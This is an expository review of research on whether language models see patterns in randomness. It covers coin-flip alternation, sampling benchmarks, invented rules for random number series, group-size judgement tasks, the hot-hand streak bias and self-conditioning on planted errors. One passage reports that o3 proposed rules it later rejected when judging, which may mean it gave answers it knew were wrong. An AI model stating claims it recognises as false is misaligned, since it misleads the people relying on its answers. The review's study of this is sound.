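People alternate too much when they make up coin flips, but models probably didn't learn to do the same by copying those flips, which seem to be rare in training text. Van Koevering and Kleinberg looked for sequences of at least ten flips in samples of public text: 500,000 documents each from Wikipedia and the web collection C4, a million from the training collection Dolma, and 115,000 from a statistics forum. They found 13 real examples in the forum, with 161 flips in total, and almost none in the other sources. Where the letters H and T do occur in a row, the text is usually computer code, and an H is more often followed by another H, so a model that copied those statistics would alternate too little.

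They also cut model-written sequences after 4 or 10 flips and asked the same model to continue them. The new flips agreed with the original ones about half the time, and no continuation matched the original exactly, as expected if the model had no stored sequence to recall. Llama 3 was a partial exception, because 97% of its sequences began with heads, tails, heads, heads. Llama 3.1 has the same tokenizer but did not do this, so the researchers attribute the pattern to training, though they could not find its source.

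This is good evidence against verbatim copying of coin flips written as letters, but weaker evidence against learning from examples in general. The developers of most of these models have not published their training data, which may include conversations written by people or other models in which an assistant flips a coin. A search for strings of H and T would also miss flips written as ones and zeros.

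The researchers also trained simple classifiers to predict the next flip from a model's internal activations. These worked about as well at the first layer as at the last, and the researchers take this to mean that information about alternation is present from the start. But in a sequence that alternates 70% of the time, guessing the opposite of the current flip is right 70% of the time. The classifiers' accuracy of 0.63 to 0.89 at the first layer may therefore show little more than that the activations encode the latest token.

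### Independent answers from newer models

Another test asks for one outcome at a time, each in a new conversation. It can show whether the answers have the right frequencies, but not whether the model has a belief about streaks, because its earlier answers are not in the context. In Van Koevering and Kleinberg's single-flip test, Llama 3 returned heads in all 660 trials at temperatures up to 1.

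*UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam et al., 2026) applied this method to newer models and harder distributions. Some of its 448 problems ask for one sample from a named distribution. Others describe a situation, such as an engineer inspecting six components that may each fail, or show a short program with random output. The researchers collected 100 separate answers to each problem and compared them with 10,000 samples from the true distribution, using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. A model fails a problem only if a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in 10,000 attempts.

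Even with this lenient threshold, no model passed 40% of the problems. GPT-5.4 passed 15% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 5%, both below the 18% passed by Qwen-3.5-2B, a far smaller model. Reasoning was off in the main tests, and turning it on raised scores only somewhat. A model that can state a distribution correctly may still be unable to sample from it. This is a weakness in any task that needs random choices, but these scores are not evidence that GPT-5.4 finds patterns in noise. A model that gives the most likely number every time would fail most of these problems even if it could state every distribution correctly.

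### Asking for an explanation

The error is easier to recognise when a model states a rule in words. Ishikawa and colleagues built 724 series of integers and showed five models the first five terms of each. Of these series, 262 were regular (arithmetic, geometric, or with differences that grow by a constant amount). Another 262 were of the same types but had one term off by one. The remaining 200 were random, half of them increasing. OpenAI's o3 judged the models' 3,620 one-sentence descriptions. A description of a random series counted as a success if it fitted the numbers or said that the series was random.

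All five models explained every arithmetic series correctly. On the random series without the increasing ones, the average success rate was only 26.8%. It rose to 78.0% when the prompt added that the model could answer "random" if it found no significant regularity:

| Model | Original prompt | "Random" allowed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 8% | 83% |
| o3 | 52% | 94% |
| o4-mini | 43% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 30% |
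| Llama 3.3 | 0% | 86% |

The original prompt began "Please explain the regularity in the following number series", which is close to an order to find a rule. A student given this question in an exam might well write a poor guess rather than nothing. Since one extra sentence changed four models' answers so much, the first set of results measures how readily the models do what the question asks at least as much as how well they perceive patterns.

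Gemini 2.5 Flash gave false rules for 70 of the 100 series even when it was allowed to answer "random". It gave that answer for 30 series, up from 17, but its success rate stayed the same because it no longer produced any of the rules that the judge had previously accepted. The other models also still gave some false rules. On the increasing random series, which look more orderly, average success reached only 56.4%.

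The second prompt may lead a model to overlook real structure because it suggests "random" as an answer. On fully regular series, success was as high as with the first prompt or slightly higher. But when one term of a difference series was altered, o4-mini called 59% of the series random under the second prompt, though four of the five terms still fitted a simple rule. The scoring counted those replies as successes. A stricter test would mix random and patterned series, ask neutrally whether there is a rule, and report missed rules separately from invented ones.

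Adding an instruction also doesn't fix every kind of biased answer. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested prompts designed to reduce several biases in GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. The prompts greatly reduced the tendency to pick the first option, but they lowered accuracy by about four points on judgement problems such as anchoring, where an irrelevant number distorts an estimate.

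### When o3 rejected its own rules

Because o3 both took the test and judged it, Ishikawa and colleagues could measure how often it accepted its own answers. Under the original prompt, it accepted only 52 of its 100 descriptions of random series. Those 52 included all 28 descriptions that called the series random, so o3 rejected 48 of the 72 actual rules it had proposed. Some of the rules from o3 and o4-mini were inventive, drawing on atomic numbers, tarot cards and telephone country codes.

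The researchers suggest that o3 either failed to check its rules or stated them despite recognising that they were wrong. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. When o3 judged a description, the prompt also told it how the series had been generated, including whether it was random. o3 did not have this information when it wrote the description, and having it may have made o3 stricter with a strange rule that did fit the numbers.

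Still, checking a rule against five numbers doesn't require a hint, so o3 must have been able to rule out at least some of the rejected rules before answering. It probably failed to do so partly because it was asked to find a regularity, since its success rate rose to 94% when it was allowed to answer "random".

### Asking for a judgement: groups, companies and coincidences

In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026) compared nine models with people on three tasks from psychology. They recruited 100 participants for each task and collected 100 answers from each model at a temperature of 1.

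In the first task, the participant reads 39 statements about animals from two communities and chooses which community a new teammate should come from. The larger community has 18 good acts and 8 bad ones, and the smaller has 9 and 4, so the proportions are identical. In the second, the participant reads 16 positive and 8 negative reports about one company, and 8 positive and 4 negative reports about another, then chooses which company's shares to buy. In the third, the participant reads two stories about suspicious coincidences and rates how far the events may be connected on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means "uncertain".

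| | Chose smaller community | Chose smaller company | Rating of connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.46 | 0.40 | 4.34 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 4.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.05 | 0.21 | 5.89 |
| GPT-5 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 5.54 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.12 | 0.43 | 6.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.17 | 0.48 | 5.94 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.28 | 0.37 | 4.14 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.11 | 0.66 | 5.12 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.32 | 0.30 | 4.58 |
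| Llama 4 Scout | 0.17 | 0.23 | 6.46 |

Mai and colleagues treat a share of 0.5 as neutral in the first two tasks and a rating of 4 as neutral in the third. By these standards, all nine models associated good behaviour with the larger community, most favoured the larger company, and most rated the connections between the events as stronger than people did. The researchers conclude that models are more prone than people to illusory patterns.

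### Why preferring the larger group can be rational

The conclusion depends on whether a chooser without illusions would be indifferent. If someone starts with a uniform prior, which treats every proportion of good acts as equally likely, the (k + 1)/(n + 2) formula for coins gives an expected proportion of 19/28, or 0.679, for the larger community and 10/15, or 0.667, for the smaller one. The larger community is a slightly better choice because there is more evidence that its members behave well. The same calculation gives 0.654 for the larger company and 0.643 for the smaller.

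An ideal chooser with this prior would never pick the smaller community. The models picked it 0.15 of the time on average, which is closer to the ideal than the human figure of 0.46. With a more optimistic prior, the preference reverses. Someone who began as if they had already seen four good acts and one bad one would put the probability of a good act at 0.710 for the larger community and 0.722 for the smaller. Indifference is correct only for someone who ignores the amount of evidence or happens to expect exactly the proportion in the data.

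Choices also exaggerate small differences. A model that always picks the better option will do so whether it is better by one percentage point or by fifty, so an extreme share is little evidence of how strong the model's association is. The prompt for the animal task even states that there is no right or wrong answer and that the study is about preference.

Mai and colleagues ran controls with four of the models. In one, both groups had equally many statements and the same proportion of good ones. In another, the larger group was still larger but had a lower proportion: 16 good acts and 8 bad, against 9 and 4. The shares choosing the smaller community were:

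| Model | Original task | Equal numbers | Larger group has lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.12 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.35 |

The control with the lower rate partly answers the objection. With a uniform prior, its expected proportions are 0.654 for the larger community and 0.667 for the smaller, so the ideal chooser described above would always take the smaller. All four models still preferred the larger one, and three of the four did the same in the corresponding version of the company task.

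But the margin is so narrow that a slightly different prior removes it. Adding two imaginary good acts and two bad ones to the uniform prior gives 19/30 (0.633) for the larger community and 12/19 (0.632) for the smaller. A chooser might also dislike uncertainty. Under the uniform prior, the standard deviation of the estimate is about 0.09 for the larger community and 0.12 for the smaller. This would not matter to someone who cared about a single act, but it could matter to someone choosing a long-term teammate or an investment, where a cautious person may accept a slightly lower average to avoid a very bad outcome.

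In the company task, GPT-5.2 chose the smaller company 43% of the time in the original version, 43% when the numbers were equal and 41% when the larger company had the lower rate. The last figure is significantly below 50%, but the amount of evidence is very unlikely to be the reason, since the figure was almost the same when the amounts were equal. GPT-5.2 seems to slightly prefer some of the statements or one company's label.

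The controls show that the number of statements influences several models even when the proportions slightly favor the smaller group, but they do not show that these models have inferred a false correlation. It would be more informative to ask each model to estimate the proportion of good acts in each group, or to make the difference in proportions so large that no plausible prior or risk aversion could justify choosing the larger group.

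### Coincidences and the meaning of "uncertain"

The third task does not involve sample sizes, but its neutral point is also doubtful. In one story, the families of the owners of all three local construction companies stay at the same guesthouse, and the companies later raise their prices sharply. This is some evidence of a price-fixing agreement, though not proof, and a reader who started out uncertain could reasonably give a rating above 4. People also gave ratings above 4 on average. Asking whether the events "may be connected" also encourages a high rating, and a reader may assume that the story mentions the guesthouse for a reason.

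The models did respond to evidence. When Mai and colleagues changed the stories so that the order of events counted against a connection, the ratings of four models fell to between 2.55 and 2.67. With direct proof of a connection, they rose to between 6.61 and 6.98. Oddly, some ratings of the ambiguous stories were close to the ratings with proof, such as GPT-5.2's 6.24 against 6.98. The gap was larger for Qwen2.5-14B, at 4.58 against 6.70. A small gap is better evidence of overconfidence than a rating's distance from 4. GPT-5.2 also averaged 6.17 across a set of ten stories, so its high ratings do not depend on the original two.

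### Reasoning, reminders and feature steering

Asking the models to think step by step reduced the effects without removing them. The average gap between models and people shrank from 31 to 20 percentage points for the communities and from 9 to 6 for the companies. The models' ratings of coincidences fell from about 24% above people's ratings to 11% above.

Mai and colleagues also tried a firmer reminder on three open models. For the first two tasks, they told the models to label and count the statements, compare only the proportions and ignore the totals. The share choosing the smaller community rose from 0.28 to 0.50 for the DeepSeek model, but only from 0.11 to 0.24 for Gemma 2 and from 0.17 to 0.25 for Llama 3. The remaining preference for the larger community need not be irrational, even though the instruction excludes any use of the totals. The models were told to choose the group with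 the higher proportion, but the proportions were equal. A model that counted correctly would still have to break the tie somehow, and favouring the larger group would not violate the instruction.

The researchers then looked for the effect inside the models. They used sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite a model's internal activations as a combination of many features, only a few of them active at a time. They compared the features with and without the reminder and took the ten that changed most. During generation, they pushed the model's internal state h in the same direction:

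h′ = h + α Σ Δs_k w_k

Here Δs_k is the change in feature k, w_k is the direction that represents it, and α is a constant set to 0.001. With no reminder in the prompt, this raised the share choosing the smaller community from 0.17 to 0.35 in Llama 3, from 0.28 to 0.57 in the DeepSeek model, and from 0.11 to 0.32 in Gemma 2. Ratings of the coincidences fell by 8% to 25%, and answer quality changed by about 5%.

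The checks on Llama 3 weaken this result. Steering with ten randomly chosen features raised the share to 0.29, which is two thirds of the effect of the selected features. On the coincidences, the random features had a little over 40% of the selected features' effect. Reversing the direction should have strengthened the supposed illusion, but it left the answers almost unchanged and made many of them invalid. A random direction of the same size had no real effect, so the features do have some influence. However, the results do not establish that the ten selected features produce the judgement.

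### Which models the results cover

Most of this evidence concerns models that are no longer the newest. The newest models in Van Koevering and Kleinberg's results on alternation are GPT-4, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5. The models in Ishikawa and colleagues' number test date from spring 2025 or earlier, and the newest in the judgement tasks is GPT-5.2, from December 2025. Abaskohi and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the first half of 2026. Li and colleagues' November 2026 study includes Qwen3.8-27B, but it examines how models weigh evidence about a biased coin, not whether they find rules in noise. None of these experiments included the newer GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1.

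The older results are a poor guide to how those models would do, because the effect of reasoning varied widely between tasks. Reasoning nearly eliminated the errors in weighing coin flips, reduced the preference for larger groups by about a third, and helped only a little with random sampling.

A tester who cannot see a model's probabilities has to rely on generated sequences and on questions, which need different amounts of data. A hundred sequences of 20 flips contain 1,900 neighbouring pairs, enough to measure a fair coin's alternation rate to within about two percentage points. With a hundred answers to a two-option question, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so a share of 0.43 cannot be distinguished from 0.5.

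## Measuring the effect of streaks without bias: lessons from the hot-hand debate

When a tester can see only the sequences a model generates, the obvious way to measure how the model reacts to streaks is to find every run of three heads and count how often a fourth head follows. This method hid evidence of streaks in basketball, and its error would be larger with language models because testers often ask them for much shorter sequences.

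### The 1985 experiment

Gilovich, Vallone and Tversky analyzed game records from two professional teams, but their central test was an experiment. Opponents in a game guard a successful player more closely, which can hide a hot hand, so the experiment had no defenders. Twenty-six players from Cornell University's men's and women's teams shot from a distance at which each was expected to make about half their shots, and they changed position after every shot. All but three took 100 shots.

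The psychologists compared each player's success rate after streaks of one, two and three hits with the rate after equally long streaks of misses. On average, the players made 49% of their shots after three hits and 45% after three misses. A difference that small could easily be due to chance, and this comparison was the psychologists' main evidence that the hot hand is an illusion.

The psychologists' test assumed that a player whose chance of success never changes would, on average, do equally well after hits and after misses. Miller and Sanjurjo proved that this is false for the kind of average the psychologists used.

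### Three flips of a coin

Suppose a researcher flips a fair coin three times, writes down every flip that comes straight after a head, and works out the share of heads among the flips written down. There are eight equally likely sequences:

| Sequence | Flips after a head | Heads among them | Share of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 0 | none |
| TTH | 0 | 0 | none |
| THT | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| HTT | 1 | 0 | 0 |
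| THH | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| HTH | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| HHT | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| HHH | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| All eight | 8 | 4 | average 5/12 |

The first two sequences have no flips after a head, so the researcher leaves them out. Across the other six, the average share of heads among flips that follow a head is 5/12. But if the researcher pools the counts instead, 4 of the 8 flips after a head are heads, as expected from a fair coin.

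The two answers differ because averaging across sequences gives some recorded flips less weight than others. Each sequence counts once in the average. HHT and HHH have two recorded flips each, so each of those flips gets half weight, and three of the four are heads. The other four sequences have one recorded flip each, which gets full weight, and only one of those four flips is a head.

Miller and Sanjurjo describe a bet that exploits this. Someone flips a fair coin four times and records the flips that follow a head. A ticket pays $10 if more than half of the recorded flips are heads and nothing if fewer than half are. If there is a tie or the record is empty, they start again. The ticket is worth $4, although it appears to be worth $5.

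### Why the average is always too low

The proof for the general case starts with the assumption that the researcher picks one recorded flip at random from a sequence. The probability that this flip is a head equals the expected share of heads, so it is enough to show that this probability is less than one half.

The researcher records each flip that follows a streak of k heads. If that flip is a head, the researcher will record the next flip too. If it is a tail, none of the next k flips can be recorded, because none of them can follow a streak of k heads. A recorded tail therefore tends to be on a shorter list, which makes it more likely to be the flip picked. The only exception is the last flip of the sequence, since nothing comes after it.

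With three flips and k = 1, the picked flip is equally likely to be the second or the third. If the second flip is on the list and is a tail, it is the only flip there, so it is always picked. If it is a head, the third flip is also on the list, so the second is picked only half the time. A picked second flip is therefore a head with probability 1/3, and a picked third flip is a head with probability 1/2. The average is 5/12, the same as in the table.

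Miller and Sanjurjo mention in passing a fix that follows from this reasoning. The bias disappears if streaks may not overlap, so that after recording a flip the researcher starts looking for a new streak with the next flip. A recorded head then no longer adds the following flip to the list. In the table, only HHT changes. Its second flip still counts as a head after a head, but it cannot also start a new streak, so the third flip is not recorded. The share of heads rises from 1/2 to 1, and the average over the six sequences becomes exactly 1/2. However, the researcher has to discard some data.

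### Longer streaks and shorter sequences

The bias grows with the length of the streak. A tail after five heads prevents the next five flips from being recorded, compared with only one flip for a tail after a single head. Long streaks are also rare, so a typical sequence has only a few recorded flips, and losing some of them greatly changes the odds that each remaining one is picked. In a long sequence with many recorded flips, the same loss changes them little.

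The next table gives the expected share of heads after a streak for a fair coin. The values for 100 flips come from simulations by Ritzwoller and Romano, and those for 20 flips come from counting over all 1,048,576 possible sequences.

| Streak | 20 flips | 100 flips |
|---|---|---|
| One head | 0.474 | 0.495 |
| Two heads | 0.415 | 0.484 |
| Three heads | 0.361 | 0.459 |

For five heads in 100 flips, the figure is only 0.35. Ritzwoller and Romano also derive an approximation for long sequences. For a fair coin it becomes

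bias ≈ −(2^k − 1) / (2n)

where n is the number of flips. Each extra head in the streak roughly doubles the bias, and doubling the length of the sequence halves it. The formula is only a rough guide for short sequences. With three heads and 20 flips, it gives −0.175, while the true bias is −0.139. For very short sequences, even the direction of the rule can fail. Two flips leave no room for a second recorded flip, so there is no bias at all.

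The bias is larger in the 1985 study's comparison of success after hits with success after misses, because the rate after three hits comes out too low and, by the same argument, the rate after three misses comes out too high. A player with a constant 50% chance who takes 100 shots will, on average, appear to shoot about 8 percentage points worse after three hits than after three misses.

### What the correction does to the basketball data

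The Cornell players looked slightly better after hits, when steady players should have looked clearly worse. To correct for this, Miller and Sanjurjo worked out the bias for each player from the player's own success rate and number of shots, then subtracted it. They did much the same for a replication by Avugos and colleagues with Olympic players, who took only 40 shots each:

| Study | After three hits | After three misses | Difference as measured | Difference after correction |
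|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cornell players, 1985 | 49% | 45% | +3 points | +13 points |
| Olympic players, 2013 | 52% | 54% | −2 points | +18 points |

(The first difference is 3 points rather than 4 because it is an average over 25 players. The twenty-sixth never made three shots in a row.) For the Cornell players, the corrected difference has a standard error of 4.7 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The difference is also large in basketball terms, since 12 points separated the best three-point shooter in the NBA from the median one in the 2015–16 season.

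After the correction, 19 of the 25 players did better after hits than after misses. The difference was statistically significant for five of them, where chance would produce one or two. The average difference was 5.4 points for streaks of two and 10 points for streaks of four, though the 10-point difference narrowly missed significance. Miller and Sanjurjo also report corrected differences of 8 points in the NBA's annual three-point contest and of 7 and 4 points in two other shooting experiments.

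They consider these estimates conservative. If players have hot spells, three hits in a row are only a rough sign of one, because a player can make three shots by luck or miss one during a hot spell. Comparing shots after hits with shots after misses then mixes hot and ordinary periods, which makes the difference between those periods look smaller than it is.

### One remarkable shooter, and too few shots

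Ritzwoller and Romano reanalysed the Cornell data with permutation tests, which Miller and Sanjurjo had also used as a check. A permutation test shuffles a player's hits and misses many times, recalculates the difference each time, and finds how often the result is at least as large as the real one. The shuffled sequences have the same length and number of hits as the original, so they contain the same bias, and the tester does not have to calculate it separately.

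For all the players together, shuffling matched the real difference only 0.4% of the time after streaks of three and 4% after streaks of two. It did so 15% of the time after streaks of one and 7% after streaks of four, so those last two results could be chance.

Ritzwoller and Romano then asked which players were responsible. This requires more caution, because ten independent tests that each have a 5% false alarm rate produce at least one false alarm 40% of the time. After they corrected for this, only Shooter 109 stood out consistently. He missed his first nine shots, soon afterwards made 16 out of 17, then missed 15 out of 18, and then made 16 in a row. Without him, only the difference after streaks of three remained significant.

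That objection is weaker than it may seem, because Miller and Sanjurjo's main measure is the difference after streaks of three. And judging by their figures for each player, leaving him out would lower the average corrected difference only from 13 points to about 11.

The objection about the amount of data is stronger. The power of a test is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size. Ritzwoller and Romano considered a case in which half of all players become 3.8 percentage points more accurate after a streak of hits and 3.8 points less accurate after a streak of misses. They regard this as a generous guess, given how much NBA players differ from one another. None of the four experiments they examined had adequate power to detect this effect with streaks of three. They estimate that an 80% chance of detecting it would require about 17,000 shots, and the Cornell experiment had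 2,515.

Detecting a 13-point effect in every player would have taken only about 1,500 shots, so the experiment was large enough to find the effect Miller and Sanjurjo reported. But small experiments tend to exaggerate the effects they detect, because a modest effect reaches significance in them only when luck inflates it. The fairest reading is that at least some players are streaky, but these data don't show how streaky the average player is.

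### Whether the fans were wrong after all

People can be right that streaks exist and still overestimate their effect. In 1985, the psychologists also asked 100 basketball fans about an imaginary player who makes half of his shots. On average, the fans expected him to make 61% of his shots after a hit and 42% after a miss, a difference of 19 percentage points after a single shot. The corrected difference in the Cornell data was only 5.4 percentage points, even after two shots.

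The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *Explaining to Gilovich about the hot hand* (2015), accepts the correction but argues that two of the three main findings from 1985 survive: fans overestimate the effect, and people see hot hands even in random sequences. Miller and Sanjurjo reply that the evidence for overestimation is unclear. They argue that bettors in the 1985 study noticed something real, because players' shooting percentage was about 7 points higher when the bettor had predicted a hit. Ritzwoller and Romano doubt that either side's evidence settles whether people overestimate the effect, because the fan survey asked hypothetical questions that may have led people to their answers, and the bets do not show what probabilities people had in mind.

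Researchers who study language models can avoid this part of the dispute because they can generate the flips with a fair coin, so they know the chance of heads is one half. A basketball player's true chance of making the next shot is unknown. If a model is told to assume a fair coin and assigns heads a probability of 0.74 after four heads, its prediction is 0.24 too high, and the tester can calculate this without first estimating whether real flips come in streaks.

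### The opposite error

Pooling the counts from all sequences gave the right answer for three flips, so it may look like a simple cure. It works only if every sequence has the same underlying success rate. Suppose that half the runs of an experiment succeed at a rate of 0.8 and half at a rate of 0.2, and that no outcome affects any other. The overall success rate is 0.5. But most successes come from the good runs, so the outcome after a success usually belongs to a good run too:

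success rate after a success = (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.68

The data contain no tendency to extend streaks, but the pooled rate after three successes is 0.79. To a tester, this would look like a strong tendency.

The same problem arises in basketball because players differ in ability. When Miller and Sanjurjo pooled all the Cornell shots, they got a difference of 17 percentage points, which exaggerates the effect of streaks. Giving each player a separate success rate removes the exaggeration but brings back the streak selection bias. After correcting for that bias, they got 13.9 percentage points.

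With language models, this error is likely when a tester combines results from different prompts, temperatures or models. If one wording makes a model favour heads and another makes it favour tails, the pooled data will contain too many repeats even if streaks have no effect on the model's output.

### Which measures of a language model are affected

In a hypothetical test, a model produces perfectly random heads and tails, and a tester asks it for several hundred sequences of 20 flips. For each sequence, the tester calculates how often heads follows three heads in a row, then averages these rates. About 23% of the sequences are excluded because they have no flip after three heads in a row, and the average over the rest will be close to 36%. Compared with an expected 50%, this would look like a strong and highly significant gambler's fallacy.

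The same bias can make guesses about random data look skilful. Suppose a model predicts tails whenever the last three flips were heads, and otherwise declines to predict. On sequences of 20 fair flips, its average success rate per sequence would be 64%, although each prediction has only a 50% chance of being right.

The common measures differ in which of the two errors they suffer from:

| Measure | Streak selection bias | Error from mixed success rates |
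|---|---|---|
| Rate after streaks, averaged over sequences | Yes, too low | Partly, because sequences without streaks drop out |
| Rate after streaks, with counts pooled | Negligible with many sequences | Yes, too high |
| Alternation rate | No | Yes, too low |
| Probability after a history the tester chose | No | No, if every prompt gets the same histories |

For the first row, averaging within sequences keeps a sequence from contributing more just because it has more successes. But a sequence with a low success rate may never include three successes in a row, and then it does not count. The Cornell data lost one player this way, the weakest shooter in the group, with a success rate of 25%.

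The alternation rate counts every pair of neighbouring flips, whatever came before it, so it avoids the selection bias. The published finding that most models alternate too much therefore needs no correction for it. But one half is the right standard only if heads and tails are equally likely. A coin with a success rate of p alternates at an average rate of 2p(1 − p), so the mixture of 0.8 and 0.2 would alternate only 32% of the time. A model biased towards one side can thus seem to alternate too little merely because it produces the other side less often.

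### Choosing the history

The best remedy is to decide in advance which histories to test. The tester gives the model a prompt that already contains three heads, then reads the probability of a fourth or samples the next flip many times. The next flip cannot influence whether the tester counts it, so there is no selection bias. Using the same histories with every prompt wording also avoids mixing different success rates.

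Supplying the streak in the prompt also takes less sampling than waiting for the model to produce one. If a model alternates 65% of the time, only about 34 flips in 100 sequences of 20 will follow four heads, compared with 100 for a fair coin. A tester who supplies the four heads can send 1,000 short requests and measure the probability of another head to within about three percentage points. If the model's probabilities are available, one request for each wording is enough.

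The histories should include streaks of tails as well as heads, to cancel any general preference for one word, and some balanced ones.

### Simulating and shuffling

If the tester has only old data, or wants to study the sequences a model writes without interference, the next best remedy is to estimate what the chosen measure would give if there were no effect. The tester simulates many fair-coin sequences and analyzes them in exactly the same way, including any rule for discarding sequences. For the model that wrote 20 flips at a time, the simulation would give 0.361, and the tester would compare the model's result with that number instead of 0.5.

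The simulated sequences must have the same lengths as the real ones, including short sequences from replies where the model stopped early. The success rate must match too, which is harder because the tester usually has to estimate it from the same data. Ritzwoller and Romano point out that corrections based on an estimated rate are only approximately right.

Shuffling each sequence avoids the need for an estimate. For streaks of one, the expected result even has a simple formula. If a sequence of n flips contains h heads, the average share of heads after a head over all possible orders is

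(h − 1) / (n − 1)

In a randomly ordered sequence with 10 heads and 10 tails, the expected rate of heads right after a head is 9/19, or 0.474. Intuitively, one head is already used up, which leaves 9 heads among the other 19 flips. For longer streaks there is no such formula, but a computer can shuffle the sequence a few thousand times and average the rate across shuffles. Subtracting that average from the measured rate gives an estimate with no bias when the order is random. Ritzwoller and Romano prove that permutation tests, which use the same kind of shuffling, are the only tests whose false alarm rate is exactly as stated for data of this kind.

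The shuffling has to stay within each sequence. In the example with success rates of 0.8 and 0.2, this preserves each sequence's success rate, so the shuffled data also show a pooled rate of about 0.68 and the false effect cancels out. Shuffling outcomes between sequences would remove the difference in success rates and make the real data look streaky by comparison.

Permutation tests have one problem that is specific to language models. They check whether the order of the flips is random, so they can give a positive result for reasons unrelated to streaks. Llama 3, for instance, began nearly all its sequences with the same four flips. A tester could leave out the opening flips, but the test would then measure only how the model continues after that opening.

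### What shuffling cannot detect

Shuffling can also miss a strong effect. For example, a model might choose each new flip according to the proportions so far, giving heads a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2) after k heads in n flips. An observer who initially considered every bias of the coin equally likely would use the same rule. The model reacts strongly to its own output, since three heads at the start raise the probability of heads on the next flip from 0.5 to 0.8.

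Its finished sequences, however, have the same statistics as sequences made by picking a coin of random bias for each one and flipping it without looking at the results. All orders of the same heads and tails are equally likely, so a permutation test detects nothing. No analysis of the finished sequences, however many there were, could tell the two processes apart.

If every sequence comes from the same prompt and settings, and the model writes no reasoning first, then only the text carries over from one token to the next. A persistently higher chance of heads in some sequences must therefore be a reaction to the flips already written. If the tester has combined several prompts, or the model reasons out of the tester's sight, the difference could instead come from the prompts or the hidden reasoning. To find out, the tester has to change the earlier flips and see whether the next flip changes.

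### Planting errors in a model's history

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) did this with mistakes instead of coin flips. They gave models a dictionary in which common five-letter words stood for numbers between −99 and 99. In the basic version, each turn named one word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and report the new total without writing out any working. The models were Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters.

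All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also declined as the conversations went on. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, whether or not that total was right, so the decline was not simply due to earlier errors being carried forward.

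Models may do worse when the prompt is longer, whatever it contains, or they may be more likely to make a mistake after seeing their own earlier mistakes. These two explanations are hard to separate using ordinary transcripts, because later turns have both more text and more mistakes before them. Measuring how often mistakes follow mistakes would not help much either, because averaging within each conversation would understate the effect, and pooling the conversations would exaggerate it if some contained harder sums.

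Sinha and colleagues therefore wrote the earlier answers themselves, in the model's usual format, and chose what share would be wrong. When every earlier answer was correct, accuracy was still lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length does some harm. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the share of planted mistakes rose. Length cannot explain this additional loss, which they call self-conditioning, because the turn was the same in each case.

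Larger models were no less prone to it, although they could carry out the basic task for longer. Models that reason before answering were not affected. This agrees with the coin-flip results, where written reasoning brought models much closer to the correct answer.

The planted mistakes form a pattern in the prompt, but they are no reason to get the next sum wrong, because the user has asked for a correct total and the dictionary needed to calculate it is still available. In this respect, the mistakes resemble the planted dialogues in a many-shot attack. Sinha and colleagues suggest that models make further mistakes because they were trained to predict likely text, and a history full of mistakes makes another one likely. Their experiment shows that mistakes in the history affect later answers, but it does not test this explanation against others.

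Some of the apparent decline could come from models correcting earlier mistakes. If a model corrected a wrong total, the scoring would record a new mistake, because the change from the previous total would not match the number the model was supposed to add. This probably explains little of the decline, because restoring the right total at turn 100 would require adding up a hundred numbers without any written working, and these models often failed to add a single number. A tester could check by counting how many of the supposed mistakes equal the true total.

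Planting a history in which half the answers are wrong shows how a model would react to it, but a reliable model may hardly ever produce such a history in normal use. To estimate how much self-conditioning hurts performance in practice, a tester would also need the model's natural error rate at each turn, which the tester can measure only in unaltered conversations.

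## Finding out why a model continues a pattern

A model that continues a pattern may be copying earlier text, inferring a rule from the statistics of the prompt, or doing something equivalent to training briefly on the examples. These explanations often predict the same output, so the output alone rarely shows which one is right. Experiments can distinguish between them by changing one feature of the prompt, or disabling one part of the model, where the change should affect the output under one explanation but not another.

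### How an induction head copies

The models in these experiments are transformers, which process text in layers. In each layer, attention heads move information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. A small network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each position separately.

Suppose the text so far is "lamp river cold stone lamp". An induction head can predict "river" with the help of another component, a previous-token head:

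1. In an early layer, the previous-token head copies information about each token into the position after it. The position of "river" now records that "lamp" came before it.
2. At the second "lamp", the induction head searches for a position that records "lamp" as its predecessor, and finds "river".
3. The induction head passes "river" on towards the output, which raises its probability as the next token.

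If the model writes "river", the same steps lead to "cold" and "stone". The heads do not need information about what the words mean or why they are in this order.

In a series of coin flips, this mechanism extends streaks. In a run of four heads, each of the first three is followed by another head, so copying favours a fifth. This is consistent with Llama 3's probability of 0.74, but something else must explain why GPT-4 assigns a probability near 1 to the end of every streak.

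Some patterns require matching more than one token. In the sequence H T T H T T H T, the earlier tails were followed by T, H, T and H, so an attention head that matches only the current token would support T and H equally. To continue the pattern correctly, the model has to match at least the last two flips.

### Which heads matter

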